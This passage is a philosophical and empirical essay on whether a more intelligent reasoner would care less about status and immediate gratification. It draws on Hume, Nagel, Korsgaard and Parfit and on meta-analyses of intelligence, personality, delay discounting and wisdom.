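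Nagel's main examples concern the future. For example, a woman will move to Rome next year and will badly want to speak Italian when she gets there, but she has no interest in the language now. Nagel thinks that she can see a reason to start learning now, because next year is as much a part of her life as today is, and that seeing this can make her want to start. A Humean will say that she must already want her life to go well, a desire that fits what Hume calls the "general appetite to good", one of his calm passions. Nagel would answer that we credit her with that desire only because she responded to the reason.

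Hume and Nagel can both explain how prudent people behave, so it is hard to decide between them by watching such people. They disagree about someone who knows that she will be miserable in Rome, and that it will really be her, but does not care. On Hume's view she lacks a passion that most of us have, while Nagel thinks she has not fully taken in that her future is real.

Nagel extends the argument to other people. He thinks that someone who sees herself as one person among others who are equally real has a reason to care about their interests. So Ruth might come to care that Tom, her rival for the post, will be miserable if he loses. This would give her a new desire without necessarily removing an old one, since she could feel for Tom and still want applause as much as before.

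Moral philosophers have a particular motive for wanting Nagel to be right. *Nagel's Internalism* explains that he wants moral requirements nobody can escape, but a moral theory that relies on desires relies on something that varies from person to person and that reason cannot assess. The philosopher Michael Huemer puts the problem differently in *Moral Motivation*. If every reason for acting depends on a desire, and beliefs about objective facts bring no desires with them, then moral attitudes, which do give people reasons, cannot be beliefs about objective facts. Huemer avoids this conclusion by denying that reason needs the help of desire. His argument shows what is at stake for ethics, but we still need independent grounds for thinking that reason can work without desire.

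Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, makes the more limited claim that motivational scepticism has no force independent of content scepticism. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason by itself tells people what to aim at. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason by itself could move them, even if it did tell them. Korsgaard argues that anyone who relies on motivational scepticism has already assumed content scepticism.

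Korsgaard accepts that a reason must be capable of moving the person who has it, but only in so far as that person is rational, and people sometimes are not. Paul Russell reports in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* that she mentions rage, grief and illness among the things that can interfere. A patient might want to recover, know that his pills will cure him and still leave them in the drawer. Hume has to say that he does not really want to recover, or that he wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks he may simply be irrational. She also imagines a creature that can work out how to get what it wants but is never moved to do it. So even ordinary means-ends reasoning moves only those disposed to respond to it, and nobody concludes from this that people have no reason to take their pills.

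Korsgaard thinks the same may hold for our ends. Suppose reason did require Ruth to care less about applause, but she still craved it. A Humean could not cite her craving as proof that she had no reason to change, since she might be like the patient. He would first have to show that reason does not require this, which is the claim of content scepticism. Korsgaard uses this point against Bernard Williams, who held that Ruth's reasons must start from her existing motivations. Korsgaard replies that those motivations might include a capacity, shared by every rational being, to respond to reasons that don't depend on any particular desire.

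Russell grants that rational people, by definition, respond to reasons, but he wants to know how reasoning gets a body to move. Korsgaard compares this to the way a sound argument convinces a rational person, and Russell replies that believing a conclusion involves no movement. In his view, her account is like explaining that a log did not catch fire because it was damp, without explaining how flames set fire to anything.

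The demand is fair, though Humeans face a version of it too, since Korsgaard's imaginary creature has both desires and beliefs about means and still does nothing. Donald Hubin (1999) answers her on another point in *What's special about humeanism*. He argues that Humean theories do connect reasons and motivation in a special and attractive way, but that both defenders and critics have misunderstood how.

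Even if Korsgaard is right, she has shown only that Ruth could be moved by a conclusion she reached through reasoning. Someone still has to show that reasoning leads to any conclusion about status. A Kantian might argue that wanting to rank above others is irrational because not everyone can do so. But not everyone can win a race either, and wanting to win one does not seem irrational.

### The man who does not mind about Tuesdays

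Whether reason can move people is a different question from whether it can be irrational to want something for its own sake. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith, a Humean about motivation, held that it can be. He argued that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that fully rational people would come to want the same things. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that the book was wrong about what makes such desires open to criticism, and looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent.

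Derek Parfit tried to settle the question with a single case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Offered a slightly painful operation on Wednesday or an agonising one on Tuesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday. Parfit rules out every mistake that Hume could appeal to. The man knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one who feels it, and that the days of the week are a convention. He will hate the pain like anyone else when Tuesday comes, and there is no further explanation for why he doesn't care about it in advance.

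Parfit thinks that this preference is irrational, and most readers are inclined to agree. If he is right, Hume's two exceptions are not the only ones. A desire can also be irrational because it draws an arbitrary line, even if it involves no false belief and no badly chosen means. The fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. Parfit makes a similar point about a man who cares about the suffering of others only when they are within a mile of him.

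It doesn't follow that the man is stupid. He could be a superb planner, who arranges for all his dental work to fall on Tuesdays and negotiates a discount for it. In the narrow sense of intelligence, he lacks nothing. (Bostrom later used both Hume and this man in defending the orthogonality thesis.)

Hume would have to say that the preference is merely strange, since he allows that a man may knowingly prefer his own lesser good. Sharon Street defends a similar reply in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks a person's reasons for acting depend in the end on what that person values, so if the man's values really do fit together, he has reason to choose the agony. Her subtitle calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics".

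Street also asks what the man would be like. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, she distinguishes two ways of understanding him. On one, his preferences change at midnight. He looks forward calmly to the operation all Monday, but on Tuesday morning he is desperate to cancel it, so on Monday he might have to pay somebody to lock him in the clinic. Once we picture this, we may suspect that the conflict between his Monday and Tuesday selves bothers us more than any single preference does. On the other, he does not mind on Tuesday either. But then it is doubtful that he is in agony, since minding it seems to be a large part of what makes agony bad.

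Chappell thinks that both readings leave something out and argues for a third. We could avoid both by imagining a man who screams throughout the operation, begs for it to stop, and says on Wednesday that he chose correctly and would do it again. His considered view never changes, and he really suffers. Street's position implies that he is making no mistake, which many people will find hard to believe. She can reply that nobody has ever met such a man, and that our sense of what is obviously irrational comes from dealing with people whose desires resemble ours. This is a reasonable explanation of the intuition, but it would work equally well if the man were irrational.

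If Parfit is right, reason can condemn at least one possible desire, which is enough to refute Hume's general claim. The desire for status needs a separate argument, because it is not obviously arbitrary in the same way. Ruth would resemble Parfit's man if she wanted admiration only from people born on a Tuesday, but wanting it from colleagues who know her work seems quite different. A critic might say that Ruth draws an arbitrary line between herself and everyone else, since she cares about her own standing and not about Tom's. That would be a reason for her to care about Tom's standing too, and she might end up caring about status more than before.

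### A status-seeker who reasons perfectly

Suppose that Ruth has always wanted admiration partly for its own sake, and that her reasoning becomes perfect overnight. Hume would expect her to stop boasting, see through flattery and lose most of her pleasure in the praise of fools. On his view, she would still want the good opinion of people she respects, unless she had a calmer passion strong enough to outweigh that desire. Sinhababu would add that she could reason her way to new desires only from desires she already had. Smith's 1987 argument implies only that some desire would be part of the explanation for whatever she went on to do.

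Nagel would expect her to change more. She would care about the woman she will be in ten years, and about Tom, whether or not she had cared about them before. She might well decide what to do about the promotion because of these concerns. But his argument gives no reason to think she would enjoy applause less.

Korsgaard would expect Ruth to do whatever reason requires, provided no grief or rage interfered. Korsgaard's 1986 paper does not specify what reason requires, and we would need a theory of that to predict whether Ruth would still seek status. For Parfit, the answer would depend on whether admiration is worth wanting for its own sake. If it is not, and Ruth sees this and responds rationally, she would stop wanting it, or at least stop acting on the desire. If it is worth something, she would want it about as much as it deserves. For Street, the answer would depend on Ruth's other values.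 Ruth might have to give up a love of applause that clashed with them, but one that fitted with them could survive any amount of reflection.

These philosophers mean different things by perfect reasoning, however. For Hume and Sinhababu, a perfect reasoner makes no mistakes about facts or means. Parfit and Korsgaard also require her to respond to the reasons there are for wanting things. So even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, and right that there is some reason against loving applause, Ruth could become the best planner in the world without responding to that reason, and keep seeking admirers for the rest of her career.

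## What studies of people show about intelligence, status and self-restraint

For about a century, psychologists have given people both ability tests and personality questionnaires. The results bear on whether clever people tend to be less ambitious than others. But a correlation between intelligence and ambition wouldn't tell us whether Ruth would become less ambitious if she woke up cleverer.

Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones combined these results in *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), which covers 60,690 relations and draws on data from millions of people. Questionnaires often use different names for the same trait, so Stanek and Ones first matched each measure to a common list of 79 personality constructs, and each cognitive test to a list of 97 abilities. Their book on the project, *Of Anchors & Sails*, explains that the personality list starts from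 five broad factors, such as extraversion, and divides them into narrower traits. Dominance belongs under extraversion, achievement under conscientiousness and modesty under agreeableness. Ambition, narcissism and self-control are compounds that combine more than one factor. The narrow traits matter here because the broad factors can hide differences between them. Extraversion as a whole has almost no correlation with general mental ability, the common factor behind scores on different cognitive tests, but dominance has a small positive one.

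Stanek and Ones also corrected the correlations for unreliability. People give slightly different answers to the same questionnaire on different days, and this noise makes two traits look less closely related than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a test and a questionnaire each had a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.09 would become 0.11. The corrected figure estimates the correlation between the traits themselves, which is stronger than the correlation between people's actual scores.

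### Ambition, dominance and modesty

These corrected correlations with general mental ability come from the book's appendix *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023) and are the ones most relevant to status and gratification. The 80% credibility interval shows how much the correlation itself seems to vary between populations or questionnaires.

| Trait | Correlation | 80% credibility interval | Samples | People |
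|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 159 | 418,630 |
| Ambition | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 | 78 | 46,473 |
| Achievement | 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.18 | 132 | 69,656 |
| Narcissism | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.12 | 15 | 8,609 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 | 17 | 3,247 |
| Modesty | −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.03 | 21 | 18,561 |
| Self-control | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.12 | 55 | 36,714 |
| Sensation seeking | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 | 79 | 24,581 |
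| Ideas | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 83 | 27,990 |

In the table, intelligence has slightly positive or near-zero correlations with dominance, ambition and narcissism, and a negative one with modesty. If intelligent people outgrew the love of status, we would expect the first three to be negative and the last to be positive. "Grandiosity and intimidation", the belief that one is superior and deserves special treatment, is not in the table but does fit that expectation. Its correlation with intelligence is −0.11, though that comes from only eight samples.

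The correlation between general mental ability and dominance is weak. Squaring 0.11 gives 0.012, so differences in ability account for about 1% of the differences in dominance. A woman who is two standard deviations above average in ability is ahead of about 98% of people. The best guess for her dominance is 2 times 0.11, or 0.22 standard deviations above average, which is ahead of about 59% of people. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 41 in 100 people as able as she is are less dominant than the average person.

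Stanek and Ones quote a rule of thumb that a correlation of about 0.10 is small but potentially important in the long run. That is reasonable for careers, since someone who is slightly more assertive in every meeting for thirty years may end up running the department. But a correlation that small isn't much help in guessing whether a particular intelligent person craves admiration.

The interval for ambition is more informative than its average because it suggests that abler people are noticeably more ambitious in some of the populations studied and noticeably less ambitious in others. Selection could produce some of this variation. If a firm hires only people who are very clever or very driven, its less clever employees will mostly be driven. A psychologist who studied only that firm would then find a negative correlation between intelligence and ambition, even if there were none outside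 it.

The table's only large correlation is for ideas, an openness trait close to need for cognition, the enjoyment of thinking. The wish to achieve has a correlation of only 0.04, but "achievement via independence", the drive to achieve goals when nobody provides a structure, has one of 0.37. This pattern partly fits Plato's view. Able people do seem keener on learning, but there is little sign that they care less about honour. They may enjoy ideas partly because they are good at them.

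### One survey with 354,547 people

About 85% of the people in the dominance data come from a single sample, Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. Stanek and Ones worried that a sample this large could distort the average, so they repeated the analysis without it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023). The correlation for dominance barely changes, from 0.11 to 0.10, but its credibility interval widens to between −0.03 and 0.24, because the large sample had made the results look more uniform than they were. The results for the other traits in the table do not change, because Project Talent supplied no data on them.

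The links between general mental ability and other traits depend heavily on one survey. Without it, the figure for industriousness falls from 0.32 to 0.13 and the figure for self-esteem from 0.25 to 0.15. Compassion falls from 0.26 to −0.01, so its apparent link with general mental ability comes entirely from that survey. The 0.26 figure is therefore weak evidence that more intelligent people are kinder.

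General mental ability also includes vocabulary and other acquired knowledge, so it is broader than the skill at prediction and planning that Ruth gained. Fluid ability, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, is arguably closer. Its correlations with dominance (0.06) and ambition (−0.04) are again tiny. Its correlation with Machiavellianism, a readiness to ignore social norms and use deceit for personal gain, is higher at 0.20, but that estimate rests on three samples and 1,070 people. If it holds up, people who reason well are slightly more willing to scheme, though they could be scheming for money or revenge as well as for respect.

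### From a trait to a motive

None of these questionnaires measures the desire for status on its own. *Whither dominance?* pointed out that "dominance" scales mix several traits together. Someone might take charge of a meeting to win colleagues' admiration, or to make sure it ends on time. Stanek and Ones define ambition as initiative, competitiveness and strong will in pursuing goals, which could describe someone determined to cure malaria anonymously. Their definition of narcissism includes a desire for admiration, but also being self-centred and exploitative. They define "ambitious risk taking" as aimed at power and status, but they have no data on how it relates to general mental ability.

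The scores also depend mostly on what people say about themselves. Choi and Anderson found that people who seem to want status get less of it. An intelligent respondent is more likely to know this and play down her ambition, though she might exaggerate it when applying for a sales job. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, argue that ability affects how people answer personality questions and that personality affects how well they do on ability tests.

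Experiments support the second half of that. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011) combined experiments in which researchers randomly offered some people a material reward for doing well on an intelligence test. Across 2,008 participants, the rewards raised scores, so people don't always do their best when nothing depends on the result. If ambitious people try harder than others on a test with nothing at stake, ambition will correlate with measured ability even if it has no connection with real ability. This last step is a guess, because the experiments varied rewards rather than ambition.

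University students and employees have already been through some selection, so they differ less in ability than the general population does, which shrinks correlations. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* notes that researchers can correct for this, but Stanek and Ones did not. Correcting for it probably wouldn't change their results much. If ability varied only two thirds as much in their samples as in the population, the usual formula would raise the correlation for dominance from 0.11 to about 0.16, which still explains less than 3% of the variation.

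Extrapolating to the most intelligent people is much riskier. Only about one person in 32,000 is at least four standard deviations above average. If the 64,083 people in the dominance samples excluding Project Talent were typical of the population, about two of them would be that able, and an ordinary test could hardly identify them. We can learn very little about those two from a straight line fitted to everyone else, and even less about an agent more intelligent than any human.

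### Waiting for a larger reward

Gratification has a better measure than status does, because researchers can watch people choose. Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, describe the usual task, which offers someone a series of choices such as $20 now or $30 in a month. Most people treat a reward as worth less the longer they must wait for it. Psychologists call this delay discounting, and a common formula for it is

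V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k is her discount rate. If she finds $20 now and $30 in a month equally attractive, then 20 = 30 / (1 + k), and k is 0.5 per month. If $21 would be enough to make her wait, k is only 0.05.

Economists often prefer a formula with a separate term for present bias, a fixed reduction in the value of anything a person cannot have immediately. Someone with a present bias of 0.8 cuts the value of every delayed reward by a fifth, whether the delay is a day or a year, and then discounts it further for the length of the wait. The fixed reduction comes closest to what people mean by a weakness for immediate gratification.

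*Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found a correlation of −0.23, meaning that more intelligent people discounted delayed rewards less. Someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence would be about 0.46 standard deviations below average in discounting, and more patient than roughly two thirds of people. Intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in discounting, which is modest but several times the figure for dominance.

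The correlation did not depend on how the studies measured discounting, which kind of intelligence they tested, or whether the rewards were all real or all imaginary. It was weaker when participants had only a chance of receiving what they chose. Shamosh and Gray found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Keidel and colleagues cite large later studies that found correlations between 0.17 and 0.31 in the same direction. In 2021 they still relied on the 2008 meta-analysis for the overall figure and suggested that a newer one might be needed to sort out the roles of age, education and the type of test.

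### Weaker desire or better planning

A person who waits a month for $30 might care less than others about having money today, or she might want money just as much and be better at getting it. Her choice could also have nothing to do with patience. *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality* (Yeh, Myerson and Green, 2021) suggests that steep discounting, which psychologists tend to blame on impulsiveness, may instead indicate poor cognitive functioning.

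This could happen through mistakes. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of gambling choices, concludes that people with lower ability make more errors, and that on some tasks those errors look like a preference for safety. Errors could easily distort measures of patience too. Suppose a woman can have $20 now or a larger sum in a month, and she sees 20 offers, from $21 up to $40. Her true preference is to take the $20 only when the alternative is $21, but she isn't paying attention and answers one question in five at random. On average she will take the immediate cash 2.8 times instead of once, and the researcher will conclude that she is impatient.

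Poverty could also explain part of the link. A man whose rent is due tomorrow has a good reason to take the $20, whatever his character, and income is also related to test scores. Yeh and colleagues fault many earlier studies for ignoring income and education. In *Who is “Behavioral”?*, Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012) studied Chilean high-school students with similar schooling and found that those with higher test scores were less likely to discount heavily over short delays, even after allowing for their parents' education and wealth.

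If some of the difference in patience is real, it could come from calculating the return on waiting or from having little appetite for immediate money. Basile and Toplak (2015), in *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence*, tried to separate good choices from merely patient ones by scoring 99 students only on offers where waiting paid off at ordinary interest rates. More intelligent students scored higher, but either explanation could account for that.

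Basile and Toplak left out offers that would be more revealing, such as a choice between $20 now and $20.10 in a year. A good planner would take the $20 and put it in the bank, while someone who doesn't care when the money arrives would wait for the extra ten cents. If intelligent people turn down poor returns like this one as readily as they wait for good ones, they are better investors, and their desire for money may be the same as anyone's.

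Brain imaging gives some support to the planning explanation. In *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting*, Shamosh and several colleagues tested 103 adults for a link between discounting and working memory, which holds a goal in mind while someone ignores distractions. People with better working memory discounted less, but working memory did not predict discounting beyond what general intelligence already predicted. Activity in a region at the front of the brain during a memory task accounted for part of the connection between intelligence and patience. This suggests that intelligent people keep the $30 in mind more easily, though it does not show that they are less tempted by the $20.

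Personality questionnaires also provide little evidence that intelligence generally weakens cravings or strengthens restraint. More intelligent people don't describe themselves as more self-controlled (the correlation is 0.01) or less fond of thrills. Stanek and Ones had expected the more pleasure-seeking forms of extraversion to have no correlation with ability or a negative one, and the figure for sensation seeking was 0.06. So intelligent people's advantage appears when they solve a problem involving two amounts and a delay, but not when they describe how they usually behave. Questionnaires are crude, however, and Keidel and colleagues report that self-rated self-control has an average correlation of only about 0.15 with discounting.

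Money is an unusual reward because people don't enjoy it until they spend it. Walter Mischel and a colleague had earlier offered children sweets, and Keidel and colleagues give a correlation of 0.29 between self-control and intelligence in that study, so the link isn't limited to money. But a child who waits for the better sweet still wants a sweet, and Socrates would have said that she measured her pleasures correctly.

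### Does ability come first?

Even if more intelligent people really are more patient, that would not show that intelligence makes them so. Children who can wait may do more homework and so become more able. Mischel's group reported that children's performance on a waiting task predicted a broad range of competencies years later, which fits this explanation, although later researchers have questioned how much it predicts. Benjamin and colleagues have some evidence that ability comes first, since elementary school grades helped to predict preferences at the end of high school. But nobody had measured how patient the children were when they earned those grades, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

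Training experiments come closer to Ruth's case, because researchers try to change people's abilities and then observe their choices. Keidel and colleagues mention one study in which working-memory training may have reduced discounting. They also report that, surprisingly, people who can picture things vividly discount more steeply. In a very small experiment, with 38 people, four weeks of practice at visualising made participants slightly less patient than a control group who had practised relaxing. One suggested explanation is that a good imagination makes the immediate reward more vivid as well as the distant one. If so, a mind that improved in every respect might not become more patient.

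Both experiments concern money and waiting. To look for an effect on the desire for status, researchers could compare children who must by law stay at school an extra year with children of almost the same age who may leave. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

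## Wisdom and contentment, from Mill to the measurements

John Stuart Mill thought great intelligence might reduce a person's peace of mind and still be worth having. People who expect it to cure a love of status often expect it to bring peace of mind as well. Mill makes his argument in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he defends the view that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Critics had said this view was fit only for pigs, and Mill answered that people can enjoy things pigs can't, such as the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings.

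### Socrates and the fool

Mill thinks that a being with higher faculties needs more to make him happy than a simpler one does, and probably suffers more acutely. Yet he thinks no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied with their lives. Mill says that anyone who sees this choice as a sacrifice of happiness is confusing happiness with content. A creature that can enjoy very little has the best chance of getting everything it can enjoy, whereas a gifted person will always feel that the happiness open to him is imperfect, though he can learn to bear it. Mill concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool would disagree only because he doesn't know both sides of the question, as Socrates does.

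Michael Hauskeller, a philosopher who has written on Mill's higher pleasures, finds the first steps of Mill's argument fairly plausible. Someone who values only pleasure can still think there are several kinds of it, and that people need specifically human kinds to stay satisfied. Hauskeller finds the appeal to judges who know both sides harder to accept.

Suppose someone offers Ruth a pill that would make her less intelligent and more cheerful. She would probably refuse it, but she might do so because she wants to go on helping her son with his maths, or because she feels that the cheerful woman would be somebody else. Neither reason would show which life is more pleasant. Mill considers several explanations for such a refusal, including pride and the love of power, and settles on a sense of dignity, which he thinks grows roughly in step with a person's faculties. He adds that dignity is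 an essential part of happiness for people who have a strong sense of it. If he is right, Ruth would lose some happiness by taking the pill. But the pill would also weaken her sense of dignity, and she might not miss what she had lost.

Mill's judges, like Plato's philosopher, may not really have known both sides. People who have lost some of their abilities through illness come closer to having lived both lives, but they may not qualify, because Mill wants judges who can still appreciate both kinds of pleasure.

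Mill considers people who loved poetry when they were young but later care only about food. He says that the capacity for nobler feelings is a tender plant, which dies if a person's work and company don't keep it alive, so these people have lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures. That is surely true of some of them, but Mill needs a separate test of whether the ability is gone, such as giving someone a free month and a shelf of books and seeing what they do. Without such a test, he would have to disqualify everyone who disagrees, as Plato did.

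Even if the judges are right, it isn't clear what they would say about status. Enjoying praise for a brilliant report takes imagination and some intellect. A pig cannot do it, so this pleasure may belong on Socrates's side of the comparison.

Mill's distinction between happiness and content does not depend on the judges, and it matters for anyone who uses questionnaires. If the fool and Socrates each rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10, the fool might say 9 and Socrates 6, although Socrates enjoys more, because Socrates is comparing his life with a better one that he can imagine.

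### Scoring wise reasoning

Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom separately from intelligence. Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2013), in *A route to well-being*, did so with a random sample of Americans. Participants read about conflicts, some between social groups and some between individuals, and told an interviewer how they thought each one would develop and why. One conflict came from a letter to an advice columnist by a friend of a married couple. The husband and wife were each pressing the friend to take sides.

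Trained coders gave marks for six habits of thought: taking the perspectives of the people involved, expecting circumstances to change, predicting more than one outcome, looking for a compromise, looking for a resolution, and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. The answer "they'll divorce, because he's selfish" would score badly. A better answer would be that the letter gives only one side and the couple may feel differently in a year.

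This is narrower than wisdom in the sense of good judgement about what is worth pursuing. The coders score how people think about a quarrel, so a manipulative person could get full marks and then use his insight to set the couple against each other.

*Looking Beyond Linear*, a review by Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf (2022), gives correlations from the study. Wise reasoning correlated at 0.17 with life satisfaction, −0.27 with negative feelings and −0.33 with depressive brooding, but only 0.01 with positive feelings. People who reasoned wisely were therefore no more cheerful than others, but they felt bad less often and brooded less, which is closer to contentment than to joy. Grossmann and colleagues report that the link between wise reasoning and well-being held when they controlled for socioeconomic factors, verbal ability and several personality traits.

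Intelligence had no such link. Its correlations with the measures of well-being averaged −0.06 for fluid ability and −0.01 for vocabulary and general knowledge. One exception was that people with larger vocabularies and more general knowledge reported somewhat fewer positive feelings (−0.22).

Interviews conducted at a single time cannot show whether wise reasoning makes people more contented or contentment helps them reason wisely. There is some evidence that wise reasoning makes people more contented. In a national American sample surveyed three times over twenty years, people with broader attitudes, which include humility about one's own knowledge, later became more satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction did not predict later attitudes in the same way. But the study measured those attitudes with a survey, not by scoring interviews.

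### What other studies of wisdom found

The 2013 result has not held up well so far. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined the available studies for each common measure of wisdom. In studies that used Grossmann's interviews or similar tasks, the correlation between wise reasoning and hedonic well-being (life satisfaction, more positive feelings and fewer negative ones) was −0.01. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.14, so a small benefit is still possible. The correlation with negative feelings, −0.27 in 2013, was 0.07 in the combined data.

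Other measures gave very different results:

| Measure of wisdom | How people get their score | Correlation with intelligence | Correlation with hedonic well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | Raters mark answers about other people's problems | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Bremen wisdom paradigm | Raters mark answers about oneself | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grossmann's wise reasoning | Raters mark answers about conflicts | 0.05 | −0.01 |
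| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | Self-report about one real conflict | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Self-report in general | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Self-report in general | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | Self-report in general | −0.01 | 0.35 |

The Berlin figure is the only correlation with intelligence in the table that is statistically distinguishable from zero. Overall, wisdom correlates at 0.21 with vocabulary and other acquired knowledge but only 0.07 with fluid ability. If the 0.07 correlation is real, a person two standard deviations above average in fluid ability would be wiser than about 55% of people. Raters in the Berlin studies also give marks for rich knowledge about life, which gives well-read people an advantage.

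Intelligence and wisdom can be weakly correlated even if wisdom requires a minimum level of intelligence. Dong and colleagues note that many researchers think intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom, and that this view has some empirical support. If this view is right, becoming more intelligent would help somebody who cannot follow both sides of a quarrel, but would do little for Ruth, who already can.

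### Why the measures disagree about happiness

People who describe themselves as wise tend to be happy, while people whose answers others judge to be wise are hardly happier than average. Part of the reason is that some wisdom questionnaires also measure happiness. For example, the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory includes the statement "My peace of mind is not so easily upset as it used to be," and anyone who agrees with that is likely to report being satisfied with life too.

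Vanity may also contribute to the link between wisdom scores and well-being. Foolish people may rate themselves higher than wise people do, because wise people know their limitations. Scores on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale correlate with people's tendency to give flattering answers about themselves (0.27). Vanity can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale have almost no correlation with that tendency (0.01) but still correlate with well-being (0.21).

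The two types of measure also cover different situations. An interview shows how wisely someone can think when a researcher presents a hard case. A typical Berlin question concerns a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. A man might discuss her tactfully for twenty minutes, then go home and shout at his own daughter about her boyfriend. Self-reports are closer to daily life, but they depend on him noticing that he shouted.

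The Berlin measure's correlation of 0.10 combines studies that had different results. In one that Glück and colleagues describe, people with wiser answers had slightly fewer positive feelings (−0.17) but also slightly fewer negative ones (−0.13), and they felt more interested, attentive and inspired (0.28). On a scale that subtracts bad feelings from good ones, the first two results nearly cancel out. The researchers took these results to mean that wise people would rather understand reality than maximise pleasant experiences. Another study found no reliable connection with feelings of either kind, but a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction. Across the Berlin studies, the link with personal growth and purpose is stronger, at 0.22.

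Glück and colleagues suspected that correlations could miss a link between wisdom and well-being. Happy people might range from very foolish to very wise, while very wise people are nearly all happy. A graph of wisdom against well-being would then have almost no one in the corner for wise and miserable people, though the correlation might be close to zero. The researchers gave four wisdom measures and three well-being measures to 155 adults aged 23 to 90, and the graphs had this triangular shape. If the pattern is real, few wise people are miserable, even though many foolish people are happy.

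A corner can also be empty because few people would fall in it by chance. If one adult in ten counted as very wise and one in ten as very unhappy, and the two were unrelated, a sample of 155 would contain only one or two people who were both. The triangle also doesn't establish the cause, since misery may make it hard to think wisely.

One finding is that people had stronger positive feelings than usual when they reasoned more wisely than usual, although those who generally reasoned wisely did not have stronger positive feelings than others. Glück and colleagues point out that the good mood may have come before the wiser reasoning.

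### Wisdom and the wish for admiration

Theorists often treat narcissism as the opposite of wisdom, since narcissists feel superior and entitled while wise people are supposed to be humble. Dong and colleagues expected a negative correlation but found a correlation of 0.04. This estimate comes from only four samples, and its confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.22, so the true figure could easily be negative. The estimate was 0.19 for self-reported wisdom and −0.11 for rated wisdom, but neither differed reliably from zero. Dong and colleagues suggest that narcissists may admit to a lack of compassion on a wisdom questionnaire but make up for it by exaggerating their insight.

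The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory comes closer to measuring whether people care about status. It defines wisdom partly as independence from outside sources of self-esteem, such as power and fame, so wise people in this sense don't need applause by definition. Whether intelligent people score higher is a factual question, and they don't seem to. The correlation is −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10, which leaves room for a weak relation in either direction but not a strong one. The scale is only a rough measure of indifference to status, because it also covers spirituality and feeling connected with the world, and because some people are proud of how little they need praise.

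### Intelligence, income and health

The finding that intelligent people are no happier than others predates research on wise reasoning. Studies in Germany, Norway and the United States had already found no link between intelligence test scores and well-being, and *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* notes that large-scale studies also found no positive relationship.

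A small positive correlation between intelligence and happiness in some populations would not be surprising. Intelligence could help people find better-paid work or manage an illness, and either could make life more pleasant. A researcher who controls for income and health removes these benefits and tests only whether the more intelligent of two equally rich and healthy people is happier. Ruth has a salary to raise and her health to look after, so the uncontrolled figure may be more useful to her.

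Health seems to matter more than income, at least in the American interviews. People who thought themselves healthier than others of their age were more satisfied with life (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, with income, education and occupation held constant) and had more positive feelings (0.24). For income, both coefficients were close to zero.

We would also expect no correlation if Mill were right about higher faculties. People with greater ability would have more to enjoy but would also expect more from life, and the two effects might cancel out, leaving their satisfaction unchanged. The data cannot distinguish this from the possibility that intelligence has very little to do with happiness.

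### Why clever people are not much wiser

The psychologists who developed the Berlin measure, led by Paul Baltes, explained the gap between intelligence and wisdom by arguing that problems in most fields of expertise have unambiguously correct answers, whereas problems that call for wisdom are ill-defined and open-ended. An intelligence test may ask which number follows 2, 6, 18 and 54, and everyone who sees the rule will answer 162. Ruth can't check her decision about the promotion against a correct answer. She has to work out what to aim for as part of the problem, and she will never find out how the other choice would have gone.

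This explanation fits the weak overall correlation between intelligence and wisdom, but it fits the details less well. The question about the 15-year-old is very open-ended, yet the Berlin measure correlates more strongly with intelligence than any other in the table. The explanation also suggests that people who are good at open-ended problems should live better, but they report only slightly more well-being than others. This may be because they are solving somebody else's problem on paper, which is easier than solving their own.

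A different explanation is that clever people are better at defending whatever they already want. Benjamin Franklin describes this in his *Autobiography*. As a young vegetarian on a ship, he smelled cod frying and hesitated between principle and inclination until he remembered seeing smaller fish in the stomachs of the cod. He decided that if fish ate one another, he could eat them, and he did. He remarks that being a reasonable creature is convenient, since one can find a reason for everything one has a mind to do.

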